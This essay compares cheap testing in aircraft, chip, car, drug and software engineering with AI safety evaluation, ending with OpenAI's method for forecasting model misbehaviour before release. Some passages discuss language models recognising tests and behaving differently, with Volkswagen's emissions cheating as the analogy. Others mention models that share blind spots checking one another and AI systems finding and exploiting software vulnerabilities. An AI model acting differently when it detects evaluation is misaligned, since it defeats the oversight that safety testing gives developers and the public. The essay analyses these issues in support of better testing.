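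In the early 1920s the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), an American government research body, built a variable-density wind tunnel inside a steel pressure tank and ran it at up to 20 atmospheres. In 1933 NACA published measurements of 78 related wing sections tested in the tunnel. Aircraft companies, including Douglas for its DC-3 airliner, chose wings from NACA's catalogue. The tunnel's airstream was more turbulent than the open sky, so NACA's engineers had to correct the results.

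Even in the early 1990s, wind tunnels could not always match the conditions of flight. Boeing tested models of the 777 at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million and extrapolated to the 40 to 50 million of an airliner at cruising speed. Engineers who extrapolate like this usually leave a margin for error and give up some performance.

### Fewer wings and more simulations at Boeing

In computational fluid dynamics, a computer divides the space around an aircraft into small cells and solves approximate equations for the flow of air through them. Forrester Johnson, Edward Tinoco and Jong Yu described its history at Boeing in *Thirty Years of Development and Application of CFD at Boeing Commercial Airplanes, Seattle* (2005). The company's engineers ran an estimated 100 to 200 of these calculations in 1973. In 2002 they ran more than 20,000, for far more complicated shapes and flows.

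Over roughly the same period, Boeing tested fewer wings in wind tunnels. Boeing (2003) said it had tested more than 50 wing configurations for the 767, an airliner of the early 1980s, and expected to test no more than a dozen for the aircraft that became the 787. Boeing (2004) put the earlier figure at "as many as 60". A chart by one of the company's chief engineers in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) shows the count falling from 77 to 11. The number therefore fell four- to sevenfold. The same chart shows a 60-fold rise in simulations, so Boeing's engineers were looking at far more designs and sending only the promising ones to the tunnel, rather than replacing each tunnel test with a simulation.

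Cost was one reason to replace physical tests with computation. *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development* (Ball, 2003) gave a price of $150,000 per configuration for testing how an engine's housing fits under the wing, so testing fifty configurations would cost $7.5 million. For two of the later engines on the 777, Boeing settled the installation design by computation alone.

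Wind tunnels kept one cost advantage over simulation. Building the physical model is expensive, but each measurement after that costs little. The first simulated result is cheap, but each later one costs about as much. A company that needs a few results to choose between designs will prefer to simulate, while one that needs tens of thousands, to cover every combination of speed and angle, may still prefer the tunnel. In the mid-2000s, Boeing was using tunnels at nine sites in five countries.

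The engineers used their extra trials mainly to make aircraft fly faster and burn less fuel. According to Ball, the 737-300 flew 0.02 Mach faster than its predecessor, and the 777's wing was faster despite being 21 per cent thicker than the technology of the 757 and 767 allowed. The summary on the chart is "less testing, lower cost, better products". Airliners also became much safer over these decades, but most of the credit usually goes to accident investigators, more reliable engines, better crew training and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

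Simulation favoured performance partly because it was most accurate in the conditions that matter for fuel use. At cruising speed, air flows smoothly over the wing and the calculations are accurate. When a wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the flow breaks away from it and the wing can stall. Raj (2024), in *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design*, judges that engineers still can't rely on standard methods for flows like these. In one example, engineers simulated a tailless combat drone using the same program with several standard turbulence models. At angles above 15 degrees, the lift predictions disagreed with one another and with wind tunnel results.

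In another example, engineers first simulated the F-22 fighter's tail fins with a coarse set of cells to save computing time, and the calculated pressure fluctuations came out far too low. A finer set gave the right answer, but they knew this only because they could compare it with wind tunnel measurements. Raj considers it nearly impossible to judge the quality of such a simulation without them. Cheaper simulation did not reduce wind tunnel testing for fighters, which often fly in the conditions that are hardest to simulate. Developing the F-22 took more than 40,000 hours of tunnel time, and developing the later F-35 took more than 48,000.

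Ball also worried in the 2008 slides that young engineers who do more simulation and less testing may not develop an instinct for when a result is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this same skill will be in short supply when AI agents produce most safety research.

### Chips that designers could rewrite

In the 1990s, an electronics company that needed a custom chip could choose between an application-specific integrated circuit and an electrically programmable logic device. A factory made the first to the company's design, and if the design had a fault, the factory had to make the chip again, at high cost and with a delay of weeks or months. The second was a ready-made chip that a designer could configure, test and change on a laboratory bench. These cheap tests used the actual chip in its actual circuit, so their results did not depend on how well a simulation matched the product.

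Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, compared how designers worked with factory-made and programmable chips on similar projects. He first studied a high-tech company in Massachusetts, then collected questionnaires from hundreds of designers across the United States (INFORMS, *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor*, 1998). Projects with factory-made chips took 2.2 times as many person-months as those with programmable chips. Thomke attributed a little over 43 per cent of the difference to the way the designers experimented.

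Suppose that a project takes 10 person-months with a programmable chip and 22 with a factory-made one. The style of experimenting accounts for about five of the 12 person-months' difference. A team that changed only its style would therefore go from 22 person-months to about 17, making it 1.3 times as productive. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the full 2.2-fold difference. The estimate also comes from a survey of designers who were not randomly assigned a type of chip.

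In this comparison, cheap experiments replaced some labour. Designers of factory-made chips had to check their work thoroughly before committing to a prototype, because mistakes were so expensive. Designers using programmable chips could build an early version, see what went wrong and fix it, so they needed less checking beforehand. Thomke's figures don't give an elasticity of substitution, however.

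Thomke also worked out when designers should switch from simulation to prototypes. A new design has many errors, and simulation finds them cheaply at first. As the errors it can reveal run out, each hour of simulation finds fewer. Designers should switch when an hour with a prototype would find more errors for the money, and that point comes sooner when prototypes are cheaper. Some of the designers switched too early because the time set aside for simulation had run out. Rivalry between simulation and prototype teams also made it harder to switch at the right time.

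A design manager quoted by EEJournal (2004) reported a bigger gain. The group had needed about 18 months for each factory-made chip, including some second attempts, but with reprogrammable chips it could finish a design of the same complexity in three or four months. The company also cut its number of designers by about 20 per cent, and some engineers resented moving to what they saw as lower technology. Programmable chips are indeed usually larger and slower than factory-made ones that do the same job, and they use more power, so the company had accepted a somewhat worse product in return for faster and cheaper development.

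### Simulated crashes at BMW

Crashing a prototype destroys a car that took months to build by hand. Gupta writes in *Experimentation Matters*, a review of Thomke's book of the same name, that BMW engineers waited months for results from physical prototypes and had lost their enthusiasm for the ideas being tested by the time crash data arrived. In a simulated crash, a computer divides the car's structure into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one bends, tears and pushes on its neighbours. Scientific American's *The Crash in the Machine* (1999) described how car makers increasingly relied on these simulations to develop safer cars faster.

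*Enlightened Experimentation* (Thomke, 2001) describes a BMW team that ran 91 simulated crashes to improve side-impact protection, then crashed two physical prototypes to check the results. Side-impact safety improved by about 30 per cent, and the two physical tests took longer and cost more than all the simulations together.

The simulations also showed that weakening the base of the pillar between the front and back doors protected passengers better than strengthening it. The engineers had expected a stronger base to help, because the pillar had folded near its base in earlier crash tests. But in the simulations, strengthening the base made the car less safe, because the pillar buckled higher up, closer to the passengers' chests and heads. With only one or two prototypes to crash, the team would have been much less likely to try a weaker base, because it seemed so obviously wrong.

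BMW has since greatly expanded its use of simulation. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) reports that the company simulated about 90,000 crashes for the latest 7 Series, and that a single simulation can occupy 300 processors for around 30 hours. At an assumed price of three cents per processor per hour, that simulation would cost $270, and all 90,000 would cost about $24 million if they all took that long. Each simulation now costs a tiny fraction of what a prototype does, but BMW runs so many that the total is large. Economists call this kind of extra use a rebound.

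*The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D* draws on 29 interviews with experts from German car makers and American universities, and divides the history of crash simulation into five phases. It finds that in each phase simulation greatly changed either how productive engineers were or what kinds of problem they could solve. The gains came in steps, as the tool improved and companies reorganised their work around it.

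Trust in simulation results took a long time to develop. By 2000, according to Norris (2016), BMW led the industry in simulations accurate enough to replace physical tests, and it needed a system to record which data had gone into each one because managers were basing expensive decisions on them. BMW later rearranged its development process so that engineers received their first physical results only after the factory's production tools were ready. This made an inaccurate simulation much more dangerous to the business, because changing the design at that stage is very expensive.

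Germany's motor transport authority now accepts some simulated crashes as equivalent to the physical tests a car must pass before it goes on sale. Inspectors from TÜV SÜD, an independent testing company, had to audit BMW's method first. BMW Group says it spent around twenty years checking simulations against physical tests, and that the simulations improved in that time from a rough tool for comparing designs to a reliable source of absolute figures. Petri is still at the first stage, because its scores are more useful for comparison than as absolute numbers.

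### How crash ratings gave simulation a target

Governments and insurers set safety targets, which is one reason BMW's engineers used so much simulation to improve safety when they could have used it only to make cars lighter or cheaper. In 1979 the American government began publishing the results of frontal crash tests run at 35 miles an hour, instead of the 30 that the law required. This let buyers compare the protection offered by cars that all met the legal minimum.

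A crash test introduced in 2012 shows the effect of a new target. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, already rated cars on a crash in which 40 per cent of the front hit a barrier, and most new cars did well. But when its researchers studied cases in which people had been badly hurt or killed in frontal crashes in well-rated cars, they found that in about a quarter of them only the outer edge of the car's front had hit something, such as a tree or a pole. They therefore designed a test in which a car drives at 40 miles an hour into a rigid barrier that meets only a quarter of its front, on the driver's side.

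The institute tried it on 11 mid-sized luxury cars. Two were rated "good", the top rating, one "acceptable", four "marginal" and four "poor". BMW's 3 Series was rated marginal. BMW had some of the best crash simulation in the world, but no major rating had yet given it a reason to focus on this kind of crash.

Car makers responded within a few years by strengthening the passenger compartment, adding energy-absorbing parts ahead of it, or shaping the front so that the car slides sideways off the barrier. The Council on Competitiveness' *Auto Crash Safety* reports that most crash tests were by then computer simulations, so car makers presumably tried most of these changes on a computer first.

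Engineers tend to neglect what a rating leaves out, and some carmakers improved only the side that the institute tested. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles, all of which had a "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned the same rating there. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year, which gave carmakers a reason to improve that side too.

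Regulation has also increased demand for simulated crash tests. TECOSIM's *History of crash tests* counts fewer than ten crash regulations in 1992 and more than 60 worldwide today, while the number of physical crash tests has risen only slightly. TECOSIM sells simulation services and so has an interest in this account, but it makes sense. Meeting 60 sets of requirements with physical prototypes alone would be extremely expensive, so cheap simulation made it easier for regulators to add requirements.

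Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the IIHS reported in 2011 that drivers of cars rated "good" in its side-impact test were 70 per cent less likely to die in a real driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". The comparison can't rule out every difference between the people who buy each kind of car, but careful driving alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to simulation. The Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* attributes the fall in American road deaths largely to seat belts and knowledge from simulations. In a 2015 study for the American road safety agency, Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 614,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, and that seat belts accounted for more than half of them. The modern three-point belt dates from 1959, long before engineers could simulate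 a crash.

### Whether drivers used up the gain

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars had not reduced road deaths. Deaths are the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each. If better cars cut that chance by 20 per cent, but drivers feel safer, take more risks and have 25 per cent more crashes, the number of deaths stays the same. Some of the extra victims would be pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from a stronger car.

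Peltzman used American data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how road deaths depended on factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He then predicted how many people would have died on the roads from 1966 to 1972 without the federal safety standards introduced in that period. The actual total was close to his prediction, but fewer people in cars and more pedestrians had died than expected.

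Later studies found a much smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers seemed to offset some of the benefit, but that the standards still saved many more lives than riskier driving took. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that had introduced seat-belt laws in different years. They found that belts reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant rise in deaths among people outside them.

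Drivers seem to compensate more for safety improvements they notice in everyday driving, such as better brakes, than for ones they can't notice, such as a better-designed door pillar. In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers took more risks.

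An AI developer is more like the taxi driver, because it sees the results of its safety tests and partly bases its next decisions on them. If the results are reassuring, it may release a stronger model sooner or give its agents more freedom. This could be reasonable if the tests are accurate, but if they aren't, cheap testing could increase the danger by encouraging the developer to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

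### What carries over to AI

Cheap testing let engineers run more tests, and customers, insurers and regulators strongly influenced how they used that capacity. This influence doesn't depend on the physics of cars, so it probably applies to AI companies too. Public safety scores could influence those companies as crash ratings influenced car makers, if buyers or regulators care about the scores. Testers would also have to keep changing the scenarios, or companies may make their models safe only in the ones tested, as some car makers reinforced only the side of the car that was crash-tested.

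Thomke's advice on switching also applies fairly directly. When further simulated audits of a model stop revealing new faults, it makes sense to spend the money on slower, more realistic tests, even if another thousand audits would cost very little.

The comparison with aircraft is much weaker when it comes to predicting large-scale results from small tests. Aircraft designers could use the Reynolds number to work out when a small test would predict a large result and why their early wind tunnels had given misleading results. Capabilities researchers have a partial equivalent in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of small training runs that predict how well a larger model will predict text. These laws are based on observed patterns rather than a physical theory, and they are less reliable for particular skills. Safety researchers have no comparable rule for predicting,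 say, how often a large model will deceive its users from how often a small one does. Cheap small-scale experiments are therefore likely to help capabilities research more than safety research, at least for questions about how a model changes with size.

AI safety researchers also have much less to check their simulations against. The American government has recorded every fatal crash on public roads since 1975. The IIHS could use data on real deaths to find a kind of crash that its ratings had missed, and later to confirm that its side-impact ratings matched the risk of dying. AI companies can gather similar records of minor faults from everyday use, but there are none for the worst outcomes that safety researchers worry about.

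A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a crash-test car can't do. The closest case from the car industry is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test was running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases while driving on ordinary roads. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

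Car makers also had far more time to improve their simulations. A steel pillar bends the same way from one year to the next, so what BMW learned from a physical crash in 2005 still helped it improve its simulations a decade later. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a test that predicted one model's behaviour may not work for its successor.

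## The limits of more testing in drug discovery, bug hunting and self-driving cars

BMW's engineers could crash a real car whenever they doubted a simulation, but drug researchers have no such quick check. Their experience is the best-known warning against relying on cheap tests, because the cost of each new drug kept rising even as many of their tools became hundreds or thousands of times more efficient.

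### Cheaper screening and dearer drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of drugs approved each year did not fall, but companies spent far more to get each one.

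Over the same period, the tools improved enormously. According to Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and automated screening then cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds tenfold.

A drug company typically starts by testing a large collection of molecules on something cheap, such as a protein involved in the disease. It then tests the best ones in cells, then in animals and finally in people, and the price of a test rises at each stage. The cheap early tests help only if molecules that score well in them also tend to work in patients.

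Scannell and Bosley put this into a mathematical model. Every molecule has a test score Y and a true clinical value R. Both follow normal distributions, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures the test's predictive validity. The company pursues a molecule if its score reaches a threshold y, and the molecule succeeds if its clinical value reaches a threshold r. The chance that a molecule the company pursues will succeed is therefore

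P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y).

A company that screens more molecules can set y higher and still have something left to pursue. For a disease in which one molecule in a hundred would work, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Correlation between test and outcome | Company pursues the best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 | Best 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
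| 0.5 | 34% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

With a correlation of 0.5, screening ten times as many molecules raises the chance of success from 34 to 46 per cent. Improving the correlation to 0.6 raises the chance to 52 per cent without any extra screening. If the correlation is 0.1, even screening a hundred times as many molecules barely raises the chance of success.

Screening more candidates sometimes helps more than improving the test. If the company had been pursuing the best 1 in 100, its chance of success would start at about 13 per cent. Screening ten times as many would raise that to 23 per cent, while the better correlation would raise it only to 19 per cent. More screening helps most when a company has a good test and has not yet used it much.

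Several mediocre tests don't make up for the lack of a good one. Scannell and Bosley worked through a case in which a tenth of all molecules would succeed and each test passes the top tenth. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9, 14 molecules must be screened for each successful one found. With two tests that each have a correlation of 0.7, the number rises to 33, and with three tests at 0.6 it rises to 70.

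A second test can even make the choice of drug worse if it mostly agrees with the first but is a poor predictor of the clinical outcome. AI safety researchers run a similar risk when they use models with shared blind spots to check one another.

### How good tests were lost and found

The search for antibiotics is the clearest historical case. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues write in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that researchers who tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals around 1930 had more success than companies that screened about ten million in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The later screens mostly looked for compounds that blocked a single bacterial protein. Many compounds could do that in a dish but could not get into a living bacterium, which the screens did not test. Testing compounds on infected mice is slow and expensive, but it covers nearly everything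 that matters.

For hepatitis C, by contrast, a new test with high validity led to drugs that more screening with the old methods could not have produced. Researchers could not grow the virus reliably in the laboratory, so they had no practical way to test drugs that attack it directly. Then they learned to make the virus's genetic material copy itself in cultured cells, which let companies screen and improve compounds. The resulting drugs cure most patients.

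Companies may have given up validity without noticing. They can easily count the molecules they screen and report the number to managers, but validity is hard to measure. Molecules that fail an early test never reach patients, so nobody learns how many good drugs the test rejected. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the validity of all the work before human trials from a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters trials. But telling those two correlations apart with confidence would take hundreds of results.

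Incentives make this worse. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it invents a better test and uses it to show that a treatment works, its rivals can pursue the same treatment without paying for the test. Similarly, an AI company that pays to find out which audits predict real behaviour may hand most of the benefit to its competitors. Public funding or a shared research programme could support this work.

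Good tests also fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Animal tests for high blood pressure led to drugs that worked well in people, and once those drugs became cheap, researchers had little reason to look for more. They moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the available tests were poor. Scannell and Bosley suggest that this gradual loss of good tests cancelled out large gains in efficiency. If AI safety follows the same course, developers will first fix the faults they can test for well, and the tests they still need will be less reliable.

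### Other causes, and what has happened since 2010

The decline also has causes unrelated to how well tests predict, such as competition from old drugs. A new blood-pressure pill has to improve on good ones that sell for about a tenth of the price of a patented drug. In 1994 about a third of American prescriptions were for generic drugs, and now more than 90 per cent are. Scannell considers competition from old drugs arguably the most important cause of the decline. It discourages research into common diseases even if new drugs for them are no harder to find.

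Another explanation is the rising price of human trials. Ruxandra Teslo, in an essay for Asimov Press, complains that trials get remarkably little systematic attention given how central they are to making medicines. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor's newsletter, accepts that trial costs are the main driver of the decline. It cites a 2024 report for the US health department in which work before human trials made up 7 per cent of the direct cost of developing a drug, and the trials about 68 per cent. On those figures, making all the earlier work free would cut the direct cost by only 7 per cent.

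This explanation is compatible with the one based on validity, because early tests decide which molecules enter the expensive trials. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, reports that about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials win approval. Revenue from each approved drug therefore has to cover the cost of about ten candidates, nine of which fail. An early test that doubled the success rate would halve the number of candidates needed for each approval, which would save far more than cheaper screening could.

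The downward trend ended around 2010, and the number of drugs approved each year has since roughly doubled. This is partly because companies turned to rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which they can build fairly accurate tests. Drugs backed by genetic evidence are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology. Drug Target Review cites Vertex and Regeneron as companies that recovered by choosing diseases this way. The gain is smaller than the count of approvals suggests, because each new drug suits fewer patients. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) still describes the core problem as poor predictive validity in the work before human trials.

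Financial returns have also partly recovered. According to the consulting firm Deloitte, large drug companies' average expected return on research fell from 10.1 per cent in 2010 to 1.5 per cent in 2019. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) puts the figure at 7.0 per cent for 2025, but at only 2.9 per cent without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Most of the improvement therefore comes from one very profitable discovery.

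Deloitte finds that AI has not yet cut research costs or sped up development across the drug industry, and that it is probably raising the cost of each drug. In *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (2026), the Yale researcher Mark Gerstein says that AI has been less successful at finding drugs than people had hoped. Scannell had expected AI to have a modest effect in the near term, because the available training data come from the same poor tests. The Century of Biology is more optimistic and cites young companies that report faster development and better trial results. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, approvals cannot yet reflect the most recent advances in AI.

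### What more machines find in software

Software engineers have a cheap test, called fuzzing, with almost none of the drug industry's validity problem. A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs. It might start with a few ordinary image files, change some of their bytes at random, and open each altered file in the software under test, often thousands of times a second. If an altered file makes the software run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. If the software crashes, the fuzzer saves the file so that a programmer can repeat the crash and find the cause.

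The fuzzer tests the real program, so a crash is a real fault, though not always one an attacker could exploit. In the error formula b² + σ²/n, b is very small for the faults fuzzing can detect, which is when more tests should help most.

In 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source software around the clock. By May 2025 it had helped programmers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit) and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects.

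Even so, each further bug gets harder to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on nearly 300 programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, it needs exponentially more machines. The number of extra bugs is roughly

a × log k,

where k is how many times more machines the fuzzer has and a depends on the software. Böhme and Falk assumed that the machines share their discoveries instantly, so the real cost would be higher.

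In notes on the paper, Reid compares finding bugs to collecting baseball cards, where the first few cards are easy to find and each new one takes longer. Bugs vary even more in rarity than cards do. One might show up in one in a million random inputs, and another in one in a billion. If there are about as many bugs at each level of rarity, every tenfold increase in testing uncovers the next level and finds about as many new bugs as the previous increase did.

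Suppose finding each additional bug requires doubling the number of machines. Finding ten more bugs then requires 1,024 times as many machines, and a tenfold fall in the price of computing pays for finding only about three more. A safety team that repeats the same kind of audit may see similar diminishing returns, though nobody has shown that faults in AI models follow this pattern.

Böhme and Falk draw a more encouraging conclusion for defenders. In their hypothetical example, Google no longer finds bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses a hundred times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and as many machines as Google would find little, because Google would already have fixed most of the bugs that the search could expose. To find another five, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many machines as Google used, or 250 million.

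### AI-found bugs, and who benefits

The exponential growth in effort applies to more of the same kind of search. A different method can find bugs that the old one would have taken centuries to reach. In November 2024 Google announced that OSS-Fuzz had found 26 vulnerabilities using fuzzing set-ups written by language models. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for twenty years. OSS-Fuzz had tested OpenSSL for years, but no one had written a set-up that reached that part of the code.

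Better models soon found bugs by reading the code. In January 2026 OpenSSL published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, and an AI system from the security company AISLE had found all of them. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each improvement in tools exposes bugs that earlier tools could not find. AISLE sells such tools, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the OpenSSL results support it.

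Attackers can use the same methods. For a short time in early 2026, AI was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders. Anthropic and Mozilla reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn such bugs into working attacks, and only two succeeded. In April it repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times.

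Repairs then became the bottleneck. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found. Incorrect reports also take up developers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and many of the others were AI-written nonsense.

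Ordinary fuzzing has probably helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders can run it before they release their software and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Rising prices for attacks on well-defended products are some evidence for this. A broker offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to break into an iPhone through its browser, and AISLE reports that a full set of bugs for attacking an iPhone can now cost $9 million. Greater demand could also have raised the price.

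The advantage shrinks if bugs are found faster than people can fix them. An attacker needs only one unfixed bug, and many organisations install fixes months late. Cheap bug-finding therefore helps well-staffed projects such as Firefox most, and may put neglected software in more danger.

AI safety researchers lack two of the conditions that made fuzzing so useful. First, a crash is more reliable evidence of a fault than an automated judge's verdict. Second, programmers can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but AI developers who retrain a model can't be sure they have removed the fault in every situation.

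### Miles needed to prove a car safe

Makers of self-driving cars have a different difficulty, which is that the failures they care about most are extremely rare. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

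3/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to cars. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that people drove. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to support various claims about deaths, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour:

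| Claim about the death rate, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| 20 per cent lower than for human drivers, if it really is | 11 billion | 500 years |

The second claim takes so much longer because estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A single death during the test would also raise the distance required for the first claim from 275 to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, testing has to start again whenever the company changes the software.

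The rule applies to language models too. If a model behaves well in 10,000 simulated conversations, its failure rate in similar conversations is probably below 3 in 10,000. With ten million such conversations a day, it could still fail 3,000 times a day. Running a million tests without a failure would lower that limit to 30 a day, so the number of tests matters for rare failures. But the limit holds only for conversations like those tested.

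Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods, such as simulation. By 2020 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. The simulated distance was more than enough for even the hardest claim in the table, but it didn't settle whether the cars were safe, because simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulation behaves like a real road.

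### Making accidents happen more often

Most simulated miles are also wasted, because nothing dangerous happens in them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Shuo Feng, Haowei Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated drivers around the test car to behave normally most of the time but to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in too closely, when it was most likely to cause a crash. The researchers then corrected the result for how rare such moves are in real traffic.

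The correction is a standard statistical method, importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of a sequence of events x on a real road, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation, the estimated crash rate after n runs is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the runs that end in a crash.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the test car crashes on 1 per cent of those trips. An ordinary simulation needs about a billion trips to produce 100 crashes. If a driver cuts in on every simulated trip, 10,000 trips produce 100 crashes, and each counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. Both methods give a rate of one crash in ten million trips, but the second needs only 1/100,000 as many simulated trips.

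Feng and colleagues reported that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At that rate, the equivalent of 275 million miles of ordinary testing would take between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. They also tried the method with a real self-driving car on two test tracks, feeding simulated surrounding traffic to the car's software.

This large gain in information per experiment depends on knowing p(x), which Feng and colleagues estimated from records of how people drive. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the records, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be half the true one, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. A situation missing from the simulation adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs on the road.

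A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how strange such situations can be. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a company that also used simulation heavily. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

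### What today's safety records rest on

The best evidence on self-driving cars now comes from public roads. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that cars with nobody at the wheel had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had in the same cities.

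Waymo could show this after a fraction of 275 million miles because injuries are much more common than deaths. At the human injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 for every 100 million miles, a car that injured nobody would need only 3.9 million miles to show that it was no worse than a human driver. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and the comparison depends on choosing a fair group of human drivers. But American regulators have required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars since 2021, so outsiders can check the count. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (2024) also compared insurance records, and found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving than for cars with human drivers.

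Deaths remain harder to assess. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Even if no crash involving them had killed anyone, that distance would show only that the death rate was probably below 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. People had in fact died in crashes in which other drivers ran into Waymo cars, and counting those deaths would raise that limit. A large fleet can gather the missing evidence much faster than Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars, since a fleet that drives three million miles a week covers 275 million in less than two years. But it does so with passengers on board, after the company has decided that the cars are safe enough to use.

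## Whether simulated tests predict how AI models behave in use

OpenAI has tested a way to forecast, before a language model is released, how often it will misbehave in use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The method works for faults that turn up in ordinary conversations. Rare and dangerous behaviour is harder to forecast because researchers usually have to provoke it with invented scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests.

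### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an OpenAI method called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take recent conversations between users and the current model, pick user messages at random, and delete everything after them. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders measure how often each known kind occurs. The researchers use that rate as their forecast. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

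The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and included only conversations from people who had allowed it to use their data. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and its coding agent, Codex. The graders tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were behaviours, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

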